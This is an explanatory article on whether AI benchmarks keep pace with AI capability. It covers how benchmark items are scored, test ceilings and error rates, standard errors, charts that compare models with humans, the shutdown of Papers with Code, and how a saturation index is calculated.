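# Do AI benchmarks keep pace with the breadth of what AI systems can do?

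## What a benchmark is and what keeping pace would mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems and track their progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and says they steer the field as well as measure it. In 1987, the leading AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods on a speech-to-text benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which contributed to a decades-long loss of interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network far outscored its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and funding returned.

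Benchmark scores now inform practical decisions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes them as evidence for the company's decisions about model release and safety. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls benchmarks a common measuring instrument that is useful when time, expertise or resources are short. It adds that they cannot serve every purpose of evaluation.

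Many people who follow AI think benchmarks are falling behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI, lists among its main findings that AI capability "is outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure it". Whether that is true depends on what "keeping pace" means, since the phrase has several meanings.

### From prompt to score

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. A scoring rule marks the model's response to each item, and the marks combine into one number, the aggregate score. The harness is the software, tools and instructions used to run the model on the test.

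A multiple-choice question shows the parts of a benchmark in their simplest form. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test, usually called MMLU, that covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Its test portion has 14,079 questions, which students collected by hand from practice exams and other free sources. In one mathematics question, which uses made-up units, 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The model must choose whether 42 baps equal 28, 21, 40 or 30 daps.

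The harness builds a prompt that opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the item with its four options, and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, without writing out a solution. The harness compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's choice. Here the correct answer is C, since 42 baps make 70 yaps, and 70 yaps make 40 daps. The item scores 1 if C has the highest probability of the four, and 0 otherwise. A model that gives C a 30% chance and B a 28% chance therefore gets the same mark as a model that is nearly certain of C. The aggregate score is the share of questions the model gets right, which was 43.9% for the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020.

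Newer benchmarks often test agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 programming tasks, 731 of them public, drawn from real software. Each task uses two consecutive versions of a program, from just before and just after a developer fixed or added something. The agent starts from the older version. The developer's changes to the program's tests are used to grade the agent's work, and the developer's other changes serve as a reference solution.

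One task concerns Open Library, an Internet Archive project to make a web page for every published book. Its import tool looks up missing book details at Amazon and one other source, and the agent has to add Google Books as a fallback. The agent receives three documents:

- a problem statement, in the style of a request from a user or developer;
- a list of requirements, for instance that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns more than one match;
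- an interface, which gives the names and locations of the functions that the tests will call.

It then works inside a container, a sealed software environment with everything the program needs to run. It has at most 50 turns to read files, edit code and run commands before it submits its changes. The harness then runs two groups of tests on the result. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the new feature works. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed before and must still pass, so that the agent cannot add the feature by breaking something else. The task counts as resolved only if the tests in both groups pass, with no partial credit. The aggregate score is the share of tasks the agent resolves on its first attempt.

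The harness matters far more here than it does for MMLU. On the public tasks, Deng and colleagues report nearly equal scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (42.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (41.8%). In a second set of runs, they also capped spending at two dollars per attempt. GPT-5 then had a clear lead, with 25.9% to Claude Sonnet 4's 17.6%, although the models and tasks were the same. When the researchers also withheld the requirements and the interface, GPT-5 fell to 8.4%. They attribute this drop largely to the tests, which can fail a working program because its function names differ from those the tests use. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes a common system for running many agent benchmarks, concludes from earlier work that a score depends on the interface, the surrounding software and the budget as well as the model.

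### The score and the capability

A score records how one model performed on one list of items, run through one harness. Leaderboard readers nearly always want to know the model's capability, which is an ability they infer from the score and can't observe directly.

Interpreting a benchmark score partly means inferring from these items how a model would do on others like them. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the agency's guidance on evaluation statistics, calls performance on the fixed list of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy without differing reliably in generalized accuracy.

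Inferring from performance on "questions like these" that a system has the ability a benchmark is named for is a larger leap. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits this inference into two conditions. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability, and the scoring rule should give a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of the inference failing. GPT-3 could spell out the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic, parentheses first and so on, but it answered 3 when given (1 + 1) × 2. It could therefore have passed a question about the acronym without reliably applying the rule.

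### Ceiling, floor and human baseline

The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score reported up to a given date. Headroom is the distance between that score and the ceiling, which is the highest score the benchmark can meaningfully give. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the ceiling and the test can no longer distinguish between them.

A perfect solver would score below 100% on a benchmark if some items have a wrong answer key or wording that allows two answers. One example is GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) found that GSM8K's share of faulty questions was larger than the share that frontier models, the most capable ones available, were reported to get wrong. The models' remaining "errors" may therefore be due more to the questions than to the models,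 and the models must be earning marks on some faulty questions too. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) cites the same work for the finding that at least 5% of GSM8K items contain a serious error, which would put a perfect solver's score at around 95%.

Stanford HAI's 42% invalid question rate for GSM8K covers only fifty questions, chosen because they looked faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong et al., 2025) used patterns in many models' answers to pick out the fifty most suspicious questions in a benchmark, then asked experts to check them. For GSM8K, 21 of the fifty proved faulty. That share measures how well the search worked and doesn't estimate the error rate of the whole test, so the 5% figure is the one to use for the ceiling.

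Errors also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from school testing to find faulty questions. It traced errors in GSM8K and in MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU, into later benchmarks that had reused the questions and treated the old answers as correct.

The ceiling on agent tasks can be hard to determine. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro with automated checks and with five software engineers per suspect task, and estimated that about 30% are broken. The best models had already reached 80.3%, well above the roughly 70% that would be possible if no model could pass a broken task. Scores can exceed 70% because some faulty tests check too little and so pass incomplete work. Others require details that the instructions never mention, and so fail correct work. Because these faults push scores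 in opposite directions, the ceiling for an honest and complete solver is unknown.

The same audit shows that the state of the art can depend on which results are counted. OpenAI describes a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score at medium effort under Deng and colleagues' two-dollar cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already scored 43.6% in their main results, which did not use that cap. Measured from that score, the rise is about 37 points instead of 57, which is still very fast.

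The floor, at the other end of the scale, is the score that a system earns with no relevant ability. Guessing among four options yields 25%, so GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU was only about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A floor can be above zero even when a test has no answers to guess. τ-bench tests agents that handle customer requests, and its airline section includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues ran a dummy agent that returned empty responses. It passed those tasks because it changed nothing, and it scored 38% overall, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time.

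The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test, and it usually lies between the floor and the ceiling. How a model compares with the baseline depends heavily on which group is chosen. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, using the scores of roughly the top 5% of exam candidates where available and educated guesses elsewhere. Stanford HAI plots each year's best model as a percentage of a human baseline. On that kind of scale, GPT-3 scored 127% against the crowd workers and 49% against the experts. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) lists among the standing complaints against benchmarks that scores are most misleading when people compare humans with machines.

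Passing a human baseline is also different from reaching a test's maximum score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that a test may keep distinguishing between models long after they have all passed the human baseline.

### The standard error of a score

Even a flawless test gives a score with some luck in it. Suppose that the authors of a test drew its items at random from a huge pool of similar ones. A fresh draw would produce a slightly different score for the same model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual measure of that variation, the standard error, for items that score either 0 or 1:

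$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

Here *s* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of items. For a score of 90% on 200 items, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 200, which is about 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. On 10,000 items, the same score has a standard error of 0.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so it runs from roughly 86% to 94% with 200 items and from 89.4% to 90.6% with 10,000.

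Standard errors also help show whether one model's lead over another could be due to chance. Suppose a second model scores 94% on the same 200 items, a 4-point lead. Miller combines two independent standard errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 2.7 points. A lead would then have to exceed about 5.3 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, so 4 points is not enough. On 10,000 items, a lead of less than one point would be enough. Because both models answered the same questions, and models tend to do worse on the same ones, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which removes the variation they share. If the two models' marks have a correlation of 0.5, the required lead drops to about 3.8 points, slightly less than the second model's lead.

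The formula assumes that items are independent, which is false when several questions concern one passage of text. For a reading test called DROP, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple one. The formula is also less accurate on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 100 items and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives an error of zero, even though the model could still fail on other questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for that score runs from about 84% to 100%. NIST adds that the simple formula suits claims about the wider universe of questions but overstates the uncertainty of claims about the fixed list alone.

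### Three questions inside "keeping pace"

Stanford HAI's chapter on technical performance raises at least three concerns about benchmarks: tests meant to last for years saturate within months, the benchmarks it charts may not capture the full breadth of what real-world use demands, and strong scores do not always translate into usefulness. A set of tests can avoid any one of these problems and still have another.

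Imagine an accounting office that does ten kinds of task and wants to choose an AI model. It starts with one very hard test on tax law, and the best model scores 35%. That leaves plenty of headroom, but the test covers only one of the ten kinds of task, so the office adds nine more tests to cover the others. Within a few months, every leading model scores between 97% and 99% on the new tests, and the office cannot tell the models apart. It writes harder versions of those nine tests, and the best scores drop to about 50%.

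Headroom and coverage both look adequate. Then an employee notices that the payroll test accepts any answer that contains the correct total, so a program that lists every plausible total passes most of the items without doing any payroll. The score no longer measures payroll ability, and the test's apparent headroom is meaningless too, because a model could use it up without getting better at the job.

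A "no" to one of these questions is not always bad news. Akhtar and colleagues found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks, but they also note that a task can count as solved if its saturated benchmark was valid. If that task were payroll, the office would welcome the result, but it would still need another test to choose between models.

The questions also require different evidence. A leaderboard with error bars and a reasonable estimate of the highest achievable score are enough to judge headroom. Judging coverage requires comparing the tests with an independent list of occupations, risks or mental abilities. Establishing what a score means takes the most work, because someone has to check the items and the scoring rule and then find out whether models that score well also do well at what the test is meant to measure.

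## How surveys turn scattered scores into trends

A leaderboard with error bars can show how much room for improvement is left on one test. Claims about benchmarks in general require scores from many leaderboards, which are hard to combine. Some tests report the percentage of correct answers, while others report an error rate, where lower is better. Guessing earns 50% on a yes-or-no test and almost nothing on a programming test. Anyone who charts progress across tests therefore has to choose a common scale first, and that choice determines much of what the chart shows.

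### Thousands of leaderboards on one map

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) tried to chart the whole of computer vision and language processing in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They gathered 3,765 benchmarks covering 947 tasks, such as image classification and question answering, from Papers with Code, a free website that linked research papers to their code and benchmark results.

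Only 1,935 of the benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates, so the rest could not show a meaningful trend. Researchers also used some datasets far more than others. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular fifth or so appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. When Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones, half of the popular ones had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the others. Long trend lines therefore come mostly from a small group of well-known tests.

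Ideally, every test would have come with a floor, set by a trivially simple program, and a ceiling, set by a gold standard such as expert performance. Hardly any did. The researchers instead measured each new record against the test's own history, using a quantity they call relative improvement:

$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

Here $R_i$ is the new record and $R_{i-1}$ is the one before it. *A*, the anchor, is the first result on the test, and *M* is the last and highest. For error rates and similar measures, they first reversed the sign so that a rise always meant progress. This took some investigation, because 87 of the measures appeared in the data with conflicting directions.

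Suppose the successive records on a test are 50%, 60%, 62% and 70%. *M* − *A* is 20 points, so the three steps have relative improvements of 10/20, 2/20 and 8/20, or 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. These values always add up to 1 because each is that step's share of all the progress on record.

The shares change whenever a model sets a new record. If the next model scores 90%, *M* − *A* grows to 40 points and the old steps shrink to 0.25, 0.05 and 0.2. The jump from 50% to 60% used to be half of all progress on the test and is now a quarter. The formula also ignores the absolute size of a gain. On a test with records of 97.0%, 97.2% and 97.6%, the last step scores 0.67, which is more than the 0.5 the ten-point jump scored before the new record.

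Relative improvement better shows when a field advanced. On language tasks, gains were modest until 2018, then large gains clustered around 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues suggest that language models improved sharply in those years, while test scores still had room to rise. They found no pattern this simple in computer vision.

They also grouped the curves by shape, using a type of neural network that places similar curves together. Only curves with at least five records over at least a year qualified, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since some benchmarks use several measures. The network sorted them into three groups:

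- 460 curves (43%) rose fairly steadily;
- 378 curves (35%) rose early and then flattened;
- 241 curves (22%) stayed nearly flat for a long time and then jumped.

The 35% of benchmarks that Ott and colleagues label "saturation/stagnation" may include tests that models have not mastered. Scores in this group soon come close to the highest that anyone has reported, which may be far below the highest possible. The curve has the same shape whether scores are stuck at 60% because nobody can do better, at 60% because researchers lost interest, or at 99%. The 654 benchmarks are also only about a sixth of the original 3,765. These curves therefore can't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that a large fraction of benchmarks "quickly trended towards near-saturation".

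Missing records are another problem. To estimate how many there were, the researchers picked 20 datasets at random and collected the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read a sample of 365 citing papers and found that 14 reported a new state of the art. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 291 such papers. Papers with Code had records from 95 papers, about a third of that number. This estimate is rough, since the 95% Wilson interval around 14 out of 365 gives a share anywhere from a fifth to just over half.

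Gaps of that size can also distort the shapes of the curves. If the 60% and 62% results in the example above had never reached the website, the curve would jump from 50% to 70%. Some of the sudden breakthroughs in the data may therefore have been gradual progress whose intermediate results were missing. Ott and colleagues present their work mainly as a study of how researchers use benchmarks, and it is safest to use it that way.

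### Charts with people as the yardstick

Two widely read charts compare scores with human performance rather than giving them as a share of past progress, which means little to people outside the field. One is in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index. The chart plots each year's best score on eleven benchmarks, starting with ImageNet in 2012, as a percentage of a human baseline.

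The other is from Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run global trends. It sets the first AI result on each test to −100 and human performance to 0. If *S* is a model's score, *H* the human score and *A* the first result, its position on the chart is

$$100 \times \frac{S - H}{H - A}$$

OSWorld, which tests agents on computer tasks, shows how the scales differ. Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within 6 points of human performance, which implies that people score about 72%. The table shows those results on all three scales, treating 12% as the first result. The values on the scale used by Ott and colleagues are the sum of the relative improvements so far.

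| Scale | A score of 12% | A score of 66.3% | A perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ott and colleagues: share of recorded progress | 0 | 1 | no fixed value |
| Stanford HAI: percentage of human baseline | 17% | 92% | 139% |
| Our World in Data: first result −100, people 0 | −100 | about −10 | about +47 |

On the first scale, the latest record always counts as complete, however much room for improvement remains. The other two give a fixed target and make it easy to see roughly when models overtook a given group of people, though they also have quirks.

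Stanford HAI's scale starts from a score of zero, so random guessing earns credit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, guessing would appear at 28% of the expert baseline. Our World in Data's scale avoids this by starting from the first result, but then the slope of each line depends on how good that first result was, so two equally steep lines can represent very different gains in score. If the first model scored 10 points below people, each further point moves the line by 10 units, while on OSWorld, where the gap was about 60 points, each point moves it by less than 2.

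The human baselines also differ between tests. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, Stanford HAI uses the 81.2% scored by expert validators. On MMMU, which has college-level questions with diagrams and other images, it uses the 88.6% scored by the best human expert. The top models scored 93% on GPQA and 88.2% on MMMU, which is 115% and just under 100% of the human baselines. Much of that gap comes from the difference in baselines. The raw scores are less than 5 points apart, and if 88.6% were the baseline for both tests, the GPQA result would plot at 105%.

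Because the baselines differ, a perfect score would be 123% on GPQA and 113% on MMMU. Someone looking only at the chart might see a line level off at 110% and conclude that progress has stalled, when the models have little room left to improve on the test.

Both charts comparing AI with humans show only the best result on each test, so the lines may come from different models, and no single model necessarily has all the abilities shown. In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led on MMMU, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus led on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Differences between models can be much larger on less well-known tests. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 50.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9%.

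The trend on a chart also depends on which benchmarks are included. Stanford HAI's chart has eleven, and on most of them AI has reached or passed the human level. The chart omits ClockBench, where people score about 90% and the best model in March 2026 scored about 56% of that. It also omits household tasks for robots, which Stanford HAI reports succeed only 12% of the time. According to the chapter, the chart is limited to tasks that "can be structurally evaluated". That choice partly explains why its lines all converge on the human level.

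A score can also depend on who ran the test. Stanford HAI collects scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements, and assumes that the companies' figures are accurate. The same chapter notes that some models have done worse in independent tests than their developers reported. Its timeline of model releases lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2% or higher on SWE-bench Verified, but a later figure, in which every model runs in the same agent software, lists it at 71.4%. The software affects the result, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone cheated. But at nearly 6 points, it is about as large as the spread across the ten best models in the later figure.

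None of these charts combines results from different benchmarks into a single score for each model. Composite indices try to do that with other methods.

### Two percentages in the AI Index

Stanford HAI's AI Index gives 76.8% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified as of February 2026. Twenty-five pages earlier, it states that performance rose "from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025", which, read on its own, seems to mean that models now solve almost every task.

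The two figures are on different scales. The sentence accompanies the human-relative chart, and the summary at the front of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) says more clearly that performance rose to "near 100% of meeting the human baseline". The baseline must be around 80% if a raw score in the high 70s is nearly equal to it. On that reading, the best models went from solving roughly half of the tasks to more than three-quarters in a year. That is fast progress, but nearly a quarter of the tasks remained unsolved. How many of those a model could fairly be expected to solve is a separate question.

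A human baseline of 80% is a little odd. The tasks are real software problems that human developers had already fixed, so in one sense the human score is 100%. A lower figure must come from particular people working under particular limits.

The other statement is wrong. Stanford HAI lists among its main findings that widely used tests have "error rates up to 42%". The 42% figure is for GSM8K, but it covers only the fifty questions that *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* flagged as suspicious. Based on that paper's method, the number itself also appears to be wrong.

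The researchers start with a large table of right and wrong answers, which for GSM8K covers 90 models and 997 questions. They assume that a model's average score captures everything the test can reveal about its ability. It follows mathematically that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, *z*:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - z)}}$$

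A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% chance. Since the chance rises with ability on every question, models that get one question right should be more likely than other models to get any other question right. A question that strong models fail and weak ones pass breaks this pattern and may be flawed.

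One such question asks for the total cost of 20 popsicles at 25 cents and 4 ice cream bars at 50 cents. The answer is 7 dollars. The automatic grader accepted "7" but rejected "7.00", so it penalised models for writing the price in the question's format.

The researchers averaged each question's correlations with all the others, using a measure designed for right-or-wrong answers. They then gave the fifty most suspicious questions to an expert. For GSM8K, the expert was a psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment. Precision@50 is the share of the fifty that the expert confirmed as faulty.

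Stanford HAI's chart keeps the axis label "Precision@50" but presents the values as error rates for whole tests. Stanford HAI also appears to have mistaken counts for percentages. The number beside each bar in the original figure is a count of faulty questions, as the Stanford AI Lab, where the work was done, also states in its summary. Each of the fifty questions is worth 2%, so every percentage must be even, but Stanford HAI's chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. The highest precision in the paper is 84%, or 42 out of 50, so the expert almost certainly confirmed 42 of the suspicious GSM8K questions, not the 21 that a rate of 42% would imply.

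For the test as a whole, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* uses labels from the earlier audit by Vendrow and colleagues, which mark 88 of the 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid. This is inconsistent with the rate of approximately 5%, or about 50 questions, given elsewhere in the paper, and with the "as many as one in twenty" in a Stanford HAI article about the research. The new search also found 16 invalid questions that the audit had missed. An error rate between 5% and 10% is a reasonable reading, which would limit a perfect solver to a score of 90% to 95%.

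The rate also depends on what counts as a fault. In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, human reviewers judged about 30 invalid. Only about two of those had ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. The other 28 or so had grading problems, such as "15.0" failing to match "15" or "3 PM" failing to match "15:00". A better grader would fix these without any change to the questions.

Even the lower rate can matter a great deal when models have similar scores. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the faulty questions were revised and second from the top afterwards. A chart that plots only each year's best model uses scores from the top of the ranking, where such faults distort the results most.

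The search method has limits too. It assumes that a test measures one ability, so a good question can look suspicious on a test that mixes several skills. It also needs answers from many models. The researchers recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which few new benchmarks can supply.

### The end of Papers with Code

Mistakes like these can be corrected as long as the underlying records are public. Papers with Code, the main collection of records for surveys like the one by Ott and colleagues, has stopped growing. It shut down in July 2025, according to the course provider Coursera, although its data remain publicly available. The site's old address now leads to a Hugging Face page of trending papers, and its leaderboards are gone, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026). CodeSOTA has an interest in this account because it presents itself as the site's successor.

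Another replacement uses the original name. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Rogge, 2026) describes a revival that Niels Rogge launched in May 2026 while working at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. He says the old site is "no longer maintained after its acquisition by Meta". On the new site, AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and Rogge was checking the results himself at launch. After a week, the site had about 3,000 evaluations. These are individual results rather than whole benchmarks, so the collection is still far smaller than the one Ott and colleagues used.

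Extending the old charts with an archive that is no longer updated can give misleading results. Ott and colleagues counted a benchmark as "disbanded" from the year in which results stopped appearing. They found the most disbanded benchmarks in 2021 and warned that this was probably partly because their own data ended. Under the same rule, every benchmark in today's archive would appear disbanded by 2026.

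The shapes of the curves would be similarly distorted. To compare the curves with ideal shapes, the researchers filled the gaps between results by repeating the last known value. Doing this past July 2025 would add a flat stretch to the end of every curve, even for tests on which models are still improving quickly. A careless survey could then report missing data as saturation.

Joining the archive to one of the new sites would avoid the flat stretch but could introduce a break in the trend. Rogge began with the models supported by Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, and is adding others gradually. The state of the art on a test would appear to fall at the join if the archive's best result came from a model outside that library, or to jump if the new site included results the archive had missed. The usual remedy is to overlap the records, so the new sites would need to enter enough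 results from before July 2025 to show how their records differ from the archive's, and then adjust for the difference.

Stanford HAI can keep updating its chart without Papers with Code, because the chart needs only one score per test per year and companies announce most of those themselves. The loss affects the records of thousands of minor tests that no company advertises. Those records showed which tests researchers had tried once or twice and then dropped, which a chart of eleven famous benchmarks can't do. They were never enough to establish whether benchmarks cover the tasks that matter. Ott and colleagues say that requires studying what each field of application needs.

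## How saturation is measured and how common it is

The flat curves that Ott and colleagues found could not show whether models had mastered a test. Akhtar and colleagues instead take a snapshot of a leaderboard and compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the uncertainty in those scores. If the gap is small relative to the uncertainty, the test no longer separates the leading models.

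### From five scores to one index

MMLU-Pro, the successor to MMLU, has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Stanford HAI lists the five best scores on it in early 2026 as 91.16%, 90.1%, 89.3%, 89.1% and 88.6%. The example below is this report's own calculation, which applies Akhtar and colleagues' formula to those scores.

1. Subtract the fifth score from the first. The gap, Δ, is 2.56 points.
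2. Raise the number of questions, *n*, to a power α, normally 0.5. This is the square root, so 12,000 questions count as about 110.
3. Calculate the standard error of the gap, using the two scores as fractions:

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0806 + 0.1010}{109.5}} \approx 0.041$$

4. Divide the gap by its standard error. *R* is 0.0256 / 0.0407, or about 0.63.
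5. Convert *R* into the saturation index, *S*:

$$S = e^{-R^2} = e^{-0.395} \approx 0.67$$

*S* is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues sort the values into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high. They count benchmarks in the top two bins as saturated. MMLU-Pro falls just below the 0.7 cutoff, but with an exponent of 0.48 instead of 0.5, its index would be 0.72 and it would count as saturated.

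Larger changes to the exponent produce completely different verdicts:

| Exponent α | Questions counted | Standard error of the gap | *R* | *S* | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0.4 points | 6.6 | almost 0 | very low |
| 0.5 | about 110 | 4.1 points | 0.63 | 0.67 | moderate |
| 0 | 1 | 43 points | 0.06 | above 0.99 | very high |

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary standard error. Measured that way, the first model leads the fifth by more than six standard errors, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. With an exponent of 0, the size of the test has no effect.

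Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the ordinary standard error the largest would look unsaturated almost automatically. That alone is a weak reason to enlarge the error, because larger tests do measure more precisely. A better reason is that the choice of questions is only one source of uncertainty. Stanford HAI estimates that changes in the prompt can shift MMLU-Pro scores by about 2 points, nearly the whole gap between first and fifth place.

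*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared neighbouring models in an MMLU-Pro top ten question by question, and checked whether each comparison had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size shown on the leaderboard. Four of the nine pairs fell short, rising to six after adjusting for similarities among questions on the same subject. A realistic error for MMLU-Pro is therefore probably larger than the 0.4 points in the table, though 4.1 points may be too high.

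Some researchers use a fixed threshold instead of a standard error. *Benchmark^2* (2026) counts two models as meaningfully different if their scores are more than 2 points apart, whatever the size of the test. By that rule, only two of the ten pairs among MMLU-Pro's top five models differ meaningfully.

The index can support the claim that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but it is weak evidence that a particular benchmark is saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated it for all 60 benchmarks using exponents of 0 and 1, the order stayed broadly the same, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.92 respectively. But only 23.3% and 18.3% of the benchmarks, respectively, stayed in the same bin. Using the top three models instead of the top five moved about half of the benchmarks to another bin.

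The label also means different things on small and large tests. An *S* of 0.7 corresponds to an *R* of about 0.6. On a 100-item test, the gap between the first and fifth models is then about 1.9 ordinary standard errors, close to the usual threshold for ruling out chance, while on a 12,000-item test it is more than six. A large test can therefore count as saturated even though these two models clearly differ.

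### What the 60 benchmarks show

Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks (29) have a saturation index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reach 0.9. These counts depend on the choice of 0.5 as the exponent, because a larger exponent would lower every benchmark's index and a smaller one would raise it.

The measured rate of saturation also depends on which benchmarks are included. Akhtar and colleagues started with 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports from major AI developers. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had a reasonably current leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. Their result mostly describes well-known text benchmarks, which developers have had the most reason to work on. Saturation could be quite different among the thousands of minor tests in the Papers with Code archive.

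The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. This trend is not statistically significant. With 60 benchmarks in three age groups, an average of 20 each, two or three benchmarks could account for the whole difference. However, age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the benchmarks' properties together, which gives the trend some support. The figure for the newest group is arguably more important than the trend, because it means many benchmarks stop distinguishing the leading models within two years.

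The other consistent predictor was size, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly because the formula includes the number of items. If two tests have identical top scores and the one with 100 items has an index of 0.9, the one with 10,000 items has an index of 0.35, two bins lower. More items do make a test more precise, but this result can't show that large tests last longer for any other reason.

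Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Two of them, BIG-Bench Hard and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, remained unsaturated despite long use. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample are older on average. Expert-written benchmarks can also become saturated. Math-500, which contains 500 mathematics problems and which the study lists as expert-written, has a saturation index of 0.92.

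Keeping the test questions private had no detectable benefit. In slides about the study, Akhtar and colleagues present private test sets as a safeguard that does not prevent saturation. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks saturate whether or not they are private, there is about a 1-in-16 chance that none of the four would be saturated. On a simple count of saturated benchmarks, even that result would therefore have missed the usual 1-in-20 standard for statistical significance. The study gives no reason to rely on keeping tests private, but it can't rule out a large benefit.

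The comparison of answer formats is better balanced, with 28 multiple-choice benchmarks and 31 that require free-form answers. Saturation was about equally common in both groups, even though multiple choice is often blamed for making tests too easy.

### Tied models on unsolved tests

Akhtar and colleagues count a tie among the top models as saturation only if it occurs near the test's ceiling. They call a tie well below the ceiling stagnation. However, their formula measures only how close the models' scores are to one another, because it uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, and the leading model always has that score.

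The top models on LiveBench, a test whose creators regularly update its questions, cluster around 79%, and its saturation index is 0.99. Math-500 has a lower index of 0.92, although its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. By this index, LiveBench is more saturated, even though its best model still misses about a fifth of the marks. Akhtar and colleagues recognise this problem and describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation.

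The standard error makes this worse because it is largest for scores near 50%. On a 500-item test, a one-point gap gives an index of 0.92 if the scores are as high as those on Math-500, but more than 0.99 if they are close to 50%. A gap in the middle of the scale therefore gets a higher saturation index than an equal gap near the top, which is the opposite of what the definition suggests. The 29 benchmarks with a high index may include many that have only stagnated.

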